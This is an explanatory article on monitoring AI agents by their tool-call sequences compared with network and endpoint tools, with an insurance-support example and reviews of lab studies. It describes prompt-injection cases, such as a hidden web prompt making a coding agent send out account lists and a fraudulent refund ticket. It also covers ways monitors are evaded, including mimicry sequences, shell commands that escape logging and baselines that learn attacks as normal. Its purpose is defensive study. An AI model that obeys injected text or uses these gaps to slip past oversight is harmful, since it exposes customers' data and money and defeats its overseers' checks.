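# Monitoring AI agents by their API call sequences, compared with network and endpoint security tools

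## AI agents' calls and what each security tool records

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions for tools to carry out. Companies use agents to write code, answer support tickets and move data between business systems. An agent calls other programs, usually through an API (application programming interface, the entry point a program offers to others), reads the reply and picks its next step. Security teams already monitor ordinary software with network and endpoint tools. Network tools, such as firewalls, evaluate packets and connections, while endpoint tools evaluate the processes, files and connections on one machine. Call-sequence monitors, a newer kind of product, evaluate an agent's tool calls together.

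The case for monitoring API call sequences is that a harmful agent may use only the connections and passwords its owner gave it, so each step looks like normal work. Whether network and endpoint security tools can recognise such harm, and whether API call monitoring does better, depends first on what each tool records.

### How an agent calls a tool

According to *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an agent usually consists of a language model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that passes prompts, tool calls and stored state between the two. The program sends the model a task and a list of available tools. If the model's reply names a tool and its arguments, the program calls the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. An agent therefore produces two streams of traffic, one to the model and one to the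 tools, and they often go to different companies. Building one doesn't take much code, and the definition that *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) adopts covers a script of a few dozen lines as well as a commercial coding assistant.

Many agents make their calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling external tools, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. In its July announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) put monthly downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion, which shows wide interest but not how many agents are at work. A tool call in MCP is a short message. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the request holds the tool's name (`get_weather`, say) and its arguments (`location: New York`), and the reply holds the result and an error flag. The call also includes the protocol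 version and some facts about the calling program, but it has no field for its purpose or the task it belongs to.

The message can travel in two ways. If the MCP server (the program that offers the tools) is local, the agent's program starts it as a subprocess and exchanges text with it over standard input and output, so nothing crosses the network at that step. If the server is remote, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a separate web request for every call, with the method and the tool's name copied into the request's headers. Before the July 2026 revision introduced these headers, a gateway had to parse the message body to learn whether it called a tool or asked for a list of tools, as Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains. Arguments stay in the body unless the server's developer marks one for copying, and the specification advises against marking passwords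 or personal data. The headers are encrypted in transit, so a gateway must decrypt the request to read them, and a firewall that only watches the traffic from outside can't.

The same revision made it harder to link an agent's calls. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of protocol-level sessions and of the header that carried a session's identifier. Any copy of a server can now receive any call. A server that needs to connect two calls gives the model a reference, such as a shopping basket number, and relies on the model to send it back. From here on, a session means all the tool calls an agent makes for one task, in order. MCP doesn't supply this list. A company can link calls using the specification's optional tracing fields, but somebody has to fill them in and collect them.

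Agents also call APIs directly, with a web request that contains a path, a credential and a body in a format chosen by the provider. Other agents reach an API by running a shell command. An agent can therefore send the same email through an MCP call, a plain web request or a shell command, and each method leaves different traces.

### What each kind of tool records

For each connection, the open-source network monitor Zeek records the time, the addresses and ports at both ends, the protocol, the duration and the number of bytes sent each way. A second log, for encrypted connections, includes the server name the client sends during the opening handshake, according to a field list hosted by ICIR, an internet research group. Canale and Soulis point out that a newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides this name, and that many model providers use content delivery networks that also serve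 unrelated sites. If a program keeps its connections open, one record may cover dozens of calls.

A network tool can read the content of calls only where the organisation decrypts the traffic, usually by routing it through a proxy that re-encrypts it before sending it on. Such a proxy can read tool names, arguments and results. The difference between a network tool and a call-sequence monitor is then mainly whether the product parses the messages and groups them into sessions, rather than where the device sits.

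An endpoint tool records which process started which, the command line used, the files opened and the connections made. It can therefore identify the program behind a connection, which a network tool cannot do. How much it records depends on how the agent runs. A coding agent that works through a shell leaves a record of many child processes. An agent that makes its web requests from inside its own process starts no shell, a limitation Canale and Soulis note for their own detection rule. An agent that runs entirely in a provider's cloud leaves nothing on the company's machines.

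API gateways, the servers that check credentials and forward requests to APIs, typically log the caller's identity, the endpoint requested, the time and the status of the reply. Central log systems collect these entries from across a company, and they could hold more detail. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for logging calls to models, requires programs to record the operation and the provider, and recommends recording counts of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). It also calls for a conversation identifier when one is available. Recording prompts, tool arguments and tool results is opt-in, with a warning that they are likely to contain personal data. If a central log lacks the text of an agent's calls, the reason may therefore be a decision about privacy or storage cost rather than a technical limit.

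Call-sequence monitors can use the names, arguments, responses and order of calls, but individual monitors use only some of these. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares a plain list of allowed tools with versions that add limits on the arguments or a required order. In *Skynet* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in agent workflows, the graph-based detectors used for comparison receive only metadata, such as the role, the type of action, the tool and its status. Metadata here means facts about a call other than its content, which is the text of its arguments and response. Two products sold as call-sequence monitors may therefore differ more from each other than either does from a proxy that decrypts traffic.

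These monitors also miss some activity, because they depend on the agent's framework to report the calls. Zheng and colleagues observe that a single shell command escapes that kind of instrumentation. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that writes a script, schedules it to run every hour and exits. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler starts the script, which opens a connection to an attacker. The agent's log ends with the scheduling, while a system-level tool on that machine records the new shell and the connection, but not the request that led to them.

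### A customer record and an email

Suppose an insurance company runs a support agent on one of its servers. A ticket arrives at 02:14, and the agent reads a customer's record, summarises it and emails the summary to an address outside the company. The table shows what each kind of security tool would record. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that nobody decrypts the network traffic and that the agent's record and email tools sit behind an MCP gateway.

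| Kind of tool | Its record of the session |
|---|---|
| Network tool | Agent server to model provider, 6 kB out, 1 kB in. To customer database, 1 kB out, 9 kB in. To model provider, 15 kB out, 2 kB in. To mail service, 3 kB out, 1 kB in. To model provider, 18 kB out, 1 kB in. |
| Endpoint tool | Process `support-agent`, running since Monday. Connections to three remote hosts. No shell, no new files. |
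| API gateway and central log | Identity `svc-support`. Tool `get_customer`, status 200. Tool `send_email`, status 200. |
| Call-sequence monitor | `get_customer(id: 8812)` returns name, phone number, policy and balance. Then `send_email(to: dana@outside.example, body: "Ms Reed holds a policy...")` returns "sent". |

The last two rows don't show the middle step of the story, the summarising, because the model does it internally between one call and the next, without using a tool. The only traces are a larger exchange with the model provider and the body of the email. A filter that looks for passages copied from the database could let the summary through, because the model has reworded it.

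The network record doesn't include the outside address, because the traffic goes to the company's mail service, as it does for every email the agent sends. The mail service's log would normally include the recipient, and a rule on outgoing mail could use it. But a support agent emails outside addresses all day, so a rule that flags them would also flag its routine emails.

The tool names, their order and the status codes are the same whether or not the session is harmful, and the byte counts are nearly the same. The agent did its job if Ms Reed wrote from her private address to ask for a summary of her policy, or if Dana is her authorised accountant. If Dana is a stranger who worded a ticket so that the agent would send her someone else's data, the session is a breach.

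An outsider can direct an agent through prompt injection, which is text, often hidden in data the agent reads, that the agent takes as an instruction. It works because a model receives its task and its data as one stream of text. Zheng and colleagues built a test case in which a coding agent had to download and build a program. The program's README file pointed to a web page containing a hidden prompt, which led the agent to read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server, using a command disguised as a build step. The agent had every permission it used, and the attack involved no stolen password or software exploit.

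A monitor that can read content can at least check the email more closely. It could compare the recipient with the address on file in the record the agent has just read, and a mismatch would be a fair reason to hold the message. But that check would also hold legitimate emails to the accountant, or to a customer who has changed her address since last year. Checking whether the address came from an outsider's ticket isn't enough either, because it came from a ticket in the legitimate case too. The cases differ in who asked and what they were entitled to, and some of that may not be recorded anywhere in the session.

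### Agents compared with people and with scripts

Security products often learn what is normal for an account and flag departures from it. For people, normal includes working hours, a usual pace and a usual path through an application's screens. The chief executive of Appknox, a mobile security company, argues in TechRadar's *The mobile app traffic your security team can't see* that agents go straight to the API, so they never generate the navigation patterns and interaction signals these baselines depend on. Activity at 02:14 can also be normal for an agent that answers tickets. The agent presents valid credentials, either its own service account's or those of the person who started it, so a check for stolen passwords finds nothing wrong.

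Fixed scripts, like agents, produce no clicks and don't follow office hours, yet companies have monitored scripts for decades. Scripts are easier to monitor because they repeat themselves. A nightly backup makes the same requests in the same order, so any deviation stands out. Bao and colleagues write that an agent given the same request takes a different and unpredictable set of system actions on each run.

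Measurements support a milder version of that. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulated and always returned the same reply to the same input, so any variation came from the models. Yagubyan scored the similarity of two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, dividing by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result from one. For example, a run of three calls and the same run with one extra call score 0.75. The average score was 0.87. Arguments varied more, with paired calls sharing 69% of their argument values on average. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps in 60% of cases.

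*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports less reassuring results. Over 8,000 runs, it counts between 2.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 4.2 (Llama 3.1 70B) distinct action sequences on identical inputs. The two findings are compatible because, as *GraphACM* (2026) points out, an exact-match count treats two sequences as different even if they differ by a single inserted action. *GraphACM* also notes that once two runs diverge, their later steps are no longer taken under the same conditions. Long sessions therefore have more room to drift than Yagubyan's short tasks, where even the hard ones averaged three calls. Yagubyan also tested models well behind the current ones. The description "a different path on each run" is probably too strong for routine work of a few steps and closer to the truth for long or vaguely worded jobs. In Yagubyan's data, ambiguous requests reduced the overlap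 in arguments to 52%.

This pattern makes monitoring difficult for the insurance company. An agent's tool names stay steady between runs, and in the email case they are identical whether Dana is an accountant or a thief. Only one argument, the recipient, differs, and arguments vary most between legitimate runs. Yagubyan found that this variation did not predict whether a task succeeded, and much of it was as trivial as "Alice" versus "alice". A monitor has to ignore such differences but still catch a wrong recipient.

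### How to score a detector

Tests of these tools often use four measures. Recall is the share of harmful sessions that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, so it reflects how often an analyst reviewing alerts finds a real problem. AUROC (the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate) is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful session above a random harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

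Precision depends on how rare harm is. Write *p* for the share of all sessions that are harmful, *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate. Then

precision = *R p* / (*R p* + *F* (1 − *p*)).

Suppose the support agent handles 10,000 sessions a day and ten are harmful. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches nine of the ten. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless sessions, so precision is 9 in 109, or roughly 8%. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. AUROC does not change with *p*, the share of sessions that are harmful, so a high AUROC on a test set where half the sessions are attacks is little guide to how many of an analyst's daily alerts will be false.

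All four measures also require someone to have decided which sessions are harmful. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* counts a call as malicious if it uses a function that the attack calls for, comes after the injected text has reached the agent, and does not occur with the same arguments when the agent does the same task without an attack. (The second condition is dropped if the injected text of a successful attack cannot be found in the run.) The insurance company cannot check the third condition for the 02:14 session because, unlike a laboratory, it has no attack-free run of the same task to compare it with.

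If a detector flags the session only after the email is sent, the flag counts towards its recall but does not stop the attack. The same work therefore estimates how many attacks would still succeed if the detector flagged the first malicious call. The estimate assumes that the system withholds a flagged call and that the agent finds no other way to carry out the attack.

### The claim under test

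One claim about network and endpoint tools is that they may record agent traffic but cannot distinguish a harmful session from a harmless one. Zheng and colleagues put it strongly. In their example, an agent tidying up code picks up a malicious instruction from a web page and plants a backdoor. An application-level monitor logs a successful "execute script" call and a system monitor logs a shell writing to a file, but they call both monitors "effectively blind". This is the semantic gap, the difference between the action a tool records and the purpose of that action. Their criticism covers tools that log an agent's calls as well as network and endpoint tools.

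Many of those who claim that existing security tools miss what agents do sell security products. A senior technical manager at ExtraHop, a company that sells network monitoring, writes in TechRadar's *Why self-running agents are creating the biggest security crisis of 2026* that firewalls and endpoint products lack the detail to follow an agent's movements inside a company, and that actions which look normal one by one may amount to a breach in sequence. He recommends decrypting and analysing all AI-related traffic on the network. This is still network monitoring, so his objection is more to encryption and sensor placement than to the type of tool. He gives the example of an agent that normally queries a database and suddenly tries to send a file to an external address, which a plain connection record may well show. Appknox, whose chief executive also makes the claim, sells security products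 too. Researchers have a weaker version of the same interest, since most of them describe the gap to introduce a prototype that closes it. Some work has no declared commercial interest. For example, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) presents a detector for tool calls and declares no competing interests.

The seller's claim may be right, and it can be tested. If it holds, a detector that has only connection records or only process records should rank harmful agent sessions barely better than chance, with an AUROC near 0.5, or should reach useful recall only by flagging a lot of legitimate work. The customer record makes that outcome plausible for one kind of attack, but Bao and colleagues' scheduled script suggests that it won't hold for every kind. Call-sequence monitors face the same low base rate of ten harmful sessions in 10,000.

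## Theoretical arguments about sequences of permitted actions

Two arguments support the claim that network and endpoint tools can't recognise a harmful agent session. One is that the same recorded event can serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, so the event alone doesn't show which purpose it served. The other is that a session can break a rule even though the agent had permission for every call in it. Both are logically sound, but their practical importance depends on how many harmful sessions they cover. Neither applies only to network and endpoint tools.

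### One event, two purposes

The first argument is about the semantic gap. Zheng and colleagues argue that a tool that watches only the operating system can't distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a compromised agent writing malicious code. If the two sessions produce identical records, a detector that relies on those records must flag both or neither.

The number of false alarms depends on how many harmful sessions leave records that ordinary work never does. Suppose 20% of them do, and the other 80% look exactly like ordinary work. A detector can catch the 20% with no false alarms. To reach 90% recall, it must also catch seven-eighths of the look-alikes, which means flagging seven-eighths of the ordinary sessions too. The argument therefore implies a limit on detection, but finding that limit requires measuring what share of harmful sessions look like ordinary work.

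Some events justify an alert whatever the agent's task was, such as a connection to an address known to belong to attackers, a process that starts encrypting every file on a disk, or one that switches off the machine's logging. Zheng and colleagues' own attack, in which a coding agent sends the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, is close to this kind. Building a program doesn't require sending that list to an outside server, so an endpoint tool that links the file access to the outgoing connection could raise an alert without knowing about the hidden prompt. Reading the list is weak evidence of an attack by itself, because many Unix programs read it for ordinary reasons.

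Whether most such events are suspicious depends on the agent's role. A support agent that starts a shell for the first time deserves attention, but coding agents start shells routinely. An agent used to test a company's defences might do everything on the list above with permission. This dependence on role helps the defender, because a company usually knows what an agent is for even when it doesn't know the purpose of a particular session.

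The gap also exists at the level of tool calls, though some cases are again easy. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to approve or block an agent's actions one at a time. When an injected instruction led the agent to forward material to an outsider, every model blocked it in all 30 trials. The email to Dana is harder because the call doesn't show whether she is entitled to the data. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate class of failure, in which a correct judgement depends on information the model can't see. It points out that this information often exists elsewhere in the company, for example in identity systems, permission records or earlier correspondence. If the insurance company keeps a list of authorised accountants, a monitor can look Dana up. Without the list, a more intelligent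 monitor would do no better than a less intelligent one.

### Permitted calls that add up to a violation

Suppose the insurance company also lets its support agent change bank details and pay refunds. A thief writes a ticket in Ms Reed's name. The agent calls `get_customer`, `update_bank`, `get_customer` again to check the change, `get_policy`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. It has permission for all six calls, but the company forbids a refund after a change of bank details in the same session until the customer has confirmed the change by phone. The refund breaks that rule only because the agent changed the bank details three calls earlier.

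A per-call permission check misses this if it looks only at the current call. The agent is allowed to issue refunds, so the refund call passes. Pandey and colleagues call the result a compositional authorization failure, in which each action passes its check when the agent takes it but the actions together break a policy. In conventional software, a programmer writes the refund procedure once and can build the confirmation into it. An agent chooses its own order of calls, and the survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent may combine tools across organisational, data and trust boundaries.

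Pandey and colleagues also measured such a failure in a running agent. They gave Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, a calendar task in which the user's consent limited how much the agent could disclose in total. With no guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it did so in 20 of 60, which is not a statistically significant difference. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every failure and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. Preventing the failures was nearly guaranteed, since this guard enforced the same limit that defined a failure. The more useful result is that checking each action's purpose hardly helped. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, so the test can't show how often agents fail this way in general.

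Rules about order and combination can catch these sessions. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. Basin (2012) summarises the conditions such policies must meet. The sequence of actions must be enough to decide whether the program has complied, and a compliant sequence must have been compliant at every earlier point. A later action therefore can't repair a violation, so the monitor can safely stop the program as soon as a violation occurs. Access rules that depend on a program's earlier actions meet these conditions.

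Schneider describes such policies as automata, simple machines that move between states as actions arrive. The refund rule needs two states. A session starts in "unchanged", `update_bank` moves it to "changed", and a logged phone confirmation moves it back. In "changed", the automaton allows every call except `issue_refund`. This rule uses tool names and their order, but not the text inside the calls. An API gateway could enforce it if the gateway can identify which calls belong to the same session and can read the confirmation log. A firewall that can't decrypt the traffic couldn't enforce it, because the tool names would be hidden.

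Other useful rules limit totals (no more than 20 customer records per session), require one step before another (authenticate the customer, then open the record) or restrict where data may go (nothing from the claims database to an outside address). *ToolFence* (2026) combines several of these, checking each proposed call against the current stage of the workflow, the evidence supporting it, its permitted scope and a limit on the number of calls.

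*LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a rule-based guard on benchmark tasks and reports how many calls it stopped for each reason. The guard stopped 411 calls because they came at the wrong time, mostly before the agent had authenticated the customer or read the relevant record. It stopped 572 for lack of authorisation, including 338 changes the customer hadn't confirmed and 268 calls on something the customer didn't own. Another 551 were invalid, nearly all from telecom agents calling tools on the customer's own device. A guard that checks one call at a time can catch invalid calls, and it can catch calls on something the customer doesn't own if it can look up ownership. Memory of the session matters for catching calls made in the wrong order and, usually, changes the customer hadn't confirmed. All these calls broke a benchmark's policy, and many were probably mistakes, so the proportions may be different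 for attacks.

All these systems depend on someone having stated the rules. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such policies, states that its monitor can't enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy. To reduce the work of writing rules, *ToolFence* has a separate model derive them from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data. This works better for an employee's request than for a support ticket, which an attacker may have written.

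### Violations that no single session shows

Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor that looks at one session at a time and never raises a false alarm can enforce one kind of rule. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but may not let the reasons for busy slots affect its answer. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are truthful and permitted, but the difference between them leaks information because only the secret reason changed.

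To state the rule exactly, write *x* for the task and other public inputs, *h* for the private information the agent reads, *D*(*h*) for the part of it that the purpose allows the agent to use, and *y* for what it discloses. For any two runs,

if *x*₁ = *x*₂ and *D*(*h*₁) = *D*(*h*₂), then *y*₁ = *y*₂.

A single run always satisfies the rule, because its disclosure equals itself. A monitor that sees only one run and never flags a compliant one therefore can't flag anything, however capable its model is. To catch such a leak, a monitor must compare runs or accept some false alarms.

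In the experiment, eight of the nine models that judged actions one by one never blocked this leak, and the ninth blocked it about as rarely as it blocked harmless actions. When Pandey and colleagues showed the models both runs together, eight of them detected the leak in all 30 trials and the other detected it in 17.

The theorem has limited relevance to ordinary monitoring because it applies only to detectors that raise no false alarms. Working detectors raise some, so they may still catch some of these leaks. It's unclear how often agents leak this way. Pandey and colleagues looked for such leaks in 80 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found none, which puts the rate for that task at no more than about 3.7% with 95% confidence. A company concerned about these leaks can rerun the same task with different secrets and compare the answers, or it can deny the agent access to the reasons.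 Watching calls more closely within one session won't help. Most of the harms that security teams worry about, such as stolen records and fraudulent refunds, don't take this form.

### Learning what normal looks like

Written rules catch only what someone thought to forbid. A monitor can instead learn normal sequences from examples and flag departures from them. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues tried this in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996) with system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system, for example to open a file or start another process.

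Their method slides a short window along the list of calls a program makes during normal work. For each call, it records which calls came one place later, two places later and so on, up to the edge of the window. It then slides the same window along a new list and counts the pairs it hasn't seen before. It ignores the calls' arguments, their timing and everything the program does between calls.

Forrest and colleagues trained their method on `sendmail`, a widely used mail server. They sent 112 test messages designed to cover its normal uses, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs of calls with a window of six. New pairs almost stopped appearing after the first 3,000 calls. With the same window, other programs differed from `sendmail` in roughly 5% to 32% of pairs. Successful attacks on `sendmail` and a printing program differed from each program's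 baseline by 0.3% to 4.2%.

Those attack scores are low but not zero, and the normal messages scored zero because the database already included them. Forrest and colleagues set no alarm threshold and reported no false positive rate. They tested one harmless fault, a loop in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other. It scored 1.8%, higher than one of the `sendmail` attacks and one run of another. An unusual sequence can therefore indicate a fault as well as an attack, which is useful to an administrator but makes alerts harder to interpret.

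*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) extended the idea with baselines collected from live use, and Sana Security later sold a product based on the technique. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) explains why the researchers profiled programs instead of users. Earlier systems profiled users, and critics complained that these systems raised false alarms because people behave erratically. A server program, by contrast, repeats a limited set of tasks along regular paths through its code.

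The 1996 method relied on that regularity and assumed that an attack would change a program's usual behavior. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss an intruder who used another person's account, because the programs would behave normally. Similarly, an agent under prompt injection can do the attacker's work with its usual access and tools.

### Windows of three tool calls

The refund example applies this method to tool calls. For simplicity, the monitor records whole windows of three calls, a variant that Forrest and colleagues also tried. It learns from two normal sessions and then checks two new ones.

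| Session | Tool calls in order | Unseen windows |
|---|---|---|
| Training: change of bank details | `get_customer`, `update_bank`, `get_customer`, `get_policy`, `send_email` | |
| Training: refund | `get_customer`, `get_policy`, `issue_refund`, `send_email` | |
| New and legitimate: refund for a customer with two policies | `get_customer`, `get_policy`, `get_policy`, `issue_refund`, `send_email` | 2 of 3 |
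| New and harmful: the thief's refund | `get_customer`, `update_bank`, `get_customer`, `get_policy`, `issue_refund`, `send_email` | 0 of 4 |

The monitor flags the customer with two policies because neither training session reads two policies in a row. It passes the thief because the first two windows of the thief's session also appear in the normal change of bank details, and the last two appear in the normal refund. The original method of recording pairs would pass the thief as well, since every pair within a window seen in training was also seen in training.

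A window of four calls would catch this theft, because it would contain both `update_bank` and `issue_refund`. But every window in the two-policy session would also be unfamiliar. And if a thief's ticket asked one extra question, the agent could make another call between those two, which might push them out of the same window. The refund automaton avoids this problem because it keeps a record of the change of bank details for the whole session. The window method does worse on the email to Dana, because that session has only two tool calls, too few to fill a window.

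Attackers can also arrange such sequences deliberately. Wagner and Soto showed in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) that an intruder could evade detection by imitating a program's normal calls.

More training data would help the customer with two policies, but it could also add to the windows the monitor accepts, from which a harmful session can be built. The monitor could also check the arguments of each call. Forrest and colleagues report in their 2008 review that researchers who did this for system calls caught more attacks, although one such system ran four to ten times slower. Speed is less of a concern for an agent session with only a handful of tool calls. The harmless variation in arguments that Yagubyan measured is a harder problem.

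### Whether agents have a stable normal

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why anomaly detection was rarely used in working networks despite its popularity in research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike any of them. Normal network traffic also varies a great deal. Errors do more harm than in a task like recommending books, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. False alarms are a bigger problem because attacks are rare. They also noted that an anomaly detector reports unusual activity, which the analyst must still connect to an actual threat.

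They advised narrowing a detector's scope rather than abandoning the approach, so that it looks for a specific kind of attack in a setting where normal activity is well understood. Whether agents suit anomaly detection therefore depends heavily on the agent. The insurance company's support agent has one job, a short list of tools and calls with named fields, which makes it a narrower setting than the traffic of a whole office network. A general assistant that can run any command on an employee's laptop is probably a worse candidate than `sendmail` was, because no fixed program determines what it does next.

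Structured calls make learning easier but give a monitor less to learn from. An agent with ten tools has only 1,000 possible windows of three calls, while Unix, with about 180 system calls, had some 34 trillion possible windows of six. A monitor can learn the agent's windows faster, but if legitimate work gradually covers most of the 1,000, few harmful sessions will contain an unfamiliar one. Agent sessions are also short. Forrest and colleagues collected an average of more than 13,000 system calls per test message, and their 2008 review describes attacks as showing up in clusters of anomalies. A session of four tool calls has only two windows of three, so a single odd step can make one or both of them unfamiliar, which is too few to form a cluster.

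An endpoint tool records far more events for the same session, but many of them come from the software that runs the agent. The extra events help only when the harmful act changes what the process does, as it would if the support agent started a shell.

Baselines also go out of date. The company may add a tool or rewrite the agent's instructions, and the provider may replace the model. A new model might check the policy again after every refund, which is harmless but would suddenly fill the log with unseen windows. In the 2008 review's comparison of the same Unix printing program at two universities, only 29% of the sequences recorded at one also appeared at the other. This figure compares places rather than dates and comes from ordinary software, so it doesn't directly measure how far agents drift, but it suggests that a vendor's ready-made baseline for "a support agent" may fit a particular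 customer poorly.

The obvious remedy is to keep retraining the monitor. The 1996 system did not allow for changes in normal behaviour, and the 2008 review warns that many later statistical methods also assumed that it would stay the same between training and use. But a monitor that learns from live sessions can also learn from attacks. If the thief's refund passes unnoticed this week, next week's baseline may include it as normal. A company can reduce that risk by running a fixed set of test tickets through the agent after every model update and training the monitor on those runs, much as Forrest and colleagues did with their 112 messages. The tests would reveal harmless changes in the agent's behaviour before customers triggered them, but only for the kinds of ticket that someone thought to include.

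## Laboratory tests on encrypted agent traffic

Researchers have begun to measure how well network tools can distinguish harmful agent sessions from ordinary work. They run agents in a laboratory, capture the encrypted traffic and train classifiers to infer what each agent was doing. One of three recent studies includes harmful runs. The other two test how well classifiers can identify the agent, model or task that produced the traffic.

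### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the content of a packet (the small unit in which a network carries data) but not its size, its direction or the time it passes. The destination address stays visible too, and often the server's name. Leaving addresses aside, a captured session is a list of packets

(*t*₁, *d*₁, *s*₁), (*t*₂, *d*₂, *s*₂), ...

where *t* is the time, *d* the direction and *s* the size in bytes.

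These numbers change with the agent's activity. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as it answered a question. When it searched the web, most of the traffic went to the model provider, because the provider runs Claude Code's searches. When it opened a particular page, the traffic also included an address lookup and the page's download. Model replies also leave patterns, because providers often stream a reply in pieces as the model writes it, and the size and timing of the pieces depend on the model and the answer.

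To train a classifier, researchers run agents many times, label each traffic capture with the right answer and convert it into a fixed set of numbers. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) cut each capture into 1,800 equal time slices and count the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice, which gives 7,200 numbers per capture. Training adjusts the classifier until its guesses match the labels, and the researchers then score it on captures they left out of training.

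*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) relies heavily on bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. Burst statistics alone gave 94% accuracy in identifying which of ten models had written a reply, compared with 96% for all 168 statistics together. In a related analysis, the total volume of the reply gave only 23%. An ordinary connection log, such as Zeek's, keeps totals for each connection and not the individual packets, so a company that wanted to use these methods would have to capture packets or compute burst statistics as the traffic passes.

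### Recognising malicious runs

Li and colleagues collected 3,114 runs across 20 tasks, using five combinations of three coding agents and different models. They group the tasks into five scenarios, four of which cover ordinary work: programming and data analysis, general questions, scientific evidence, and operating applications such as a calendar. The fifth is cybersecurity misuse, with 416 runs of three tasks. In these, the agent writes code for known attack techniques, tries to escape from a restricted Python environment (a sandbox), or attacks a deliberately vulnerable practice web shop.

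Researchers tested 13 existing methods on encrypted agent traffic. Five come from research on classifying encrypted connections, and eight from research on guessing which website a person is visiting. The test set held 189 benign and 20 malicious agent runs. All 13 methods labelled more than 90% of the runs correctly, but a method that labelled every run benign would also get 189 of the 209 right, or 90.4%. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

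The table shows eight of the methods, with rates converted into numbers of runs. The false alarm counts for AWF and Tik-Tok are derived from their accuracy.

| Method | What it judges | Accuracy | Malicious runs caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 189) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everything benign | | 0.904 | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | Whole run | 0.904 | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | One connection at a time | 0.923 | 4 | 0 |
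| YaTC, NetMamba | One connection at a time | 0.928 | 5 | 0 |
| TFusion, TrafficFormer | One connection at a time | 0.933 | 6 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | Whole run | 0.976 | 17 | 2 |
| Tik-Tok | Whole run | 0.981 | At least 16 | At most 4 |

AWF raised three correct alarms and three false ones, so its accuracy equals that of a method that never raises an alarm. Deep Fingerprinting did far better, with a recall of 0.850 at a false positive rate of 0.011, using only the direction of each run's first 5,000 packets. Tik-Tok, which adds timing, made four errors in 209 runs. FlowLens had a recall of 0.20. Its four statistics (packet count, total bytes, duration and a typical gap between packets) come closest to an ordinary connection log.

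All five methods that judge one connection at a time had a recall of 0.30 or less, while six of the eight that judge a whole run reached at least 0.5. A run in this dataset has about 89 connections on average, so a few suspicious ones can be outvoted. This supports the idea that a whole session provides more evidence than its connections do separately, and the methods used that evidence without reading any tool calls. Part of the gap may come from the test's design, though. Li and colleagues used accuracy to choose how to combine the connection results, which on mostly benign data favours settings that rarely raise an alarm. The connection methods may rank runs better than their recall suggests, but Li and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure this.

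Detection also depended heavily on the type of attack. YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer caught nearly every attack on the practice shop but none of the malicious coding or sandbox runs. Scanning a website and sending it hostile commands creates traffic that ordinary coding doesn't, while writing malicious code looks much like writing any other code. According to Li and colleagues, the visible differences are mainly repeated attempts to get past restrictions, extra model calls and changes of strategy. Tik-Tok and three other whole-run methods did relatively well on all three tasks, so the malicious coding and sandbox runs did differ from ordinary coding.

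### How far the result carries

Twenty malicious runs is a small sample. At 95% confidence, catching 17 of them is consistent with a true recall of about 62% to 97%, and two false alarms in 189 benign runs are consistent with a false positive rate of about 0.1% to 3.8%.

The split between training and test data probably inflates the methods' scores. Li and colleagues divided the runs at random within each task, so every test run came from a task that also appeared in training. The 3,114 runs cover only 659 distinct assignments, so a classifier may have trained on another agent's attempt at the same assignment it was later tested on. Since all the malicious runs come from three tasks, a classifier could score well by recognising those tasks without learning anything general about misuse. Testing these methods, and detectors that read tool calls, on tasks left out of training would show whether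 they can recognise misuse more generally.

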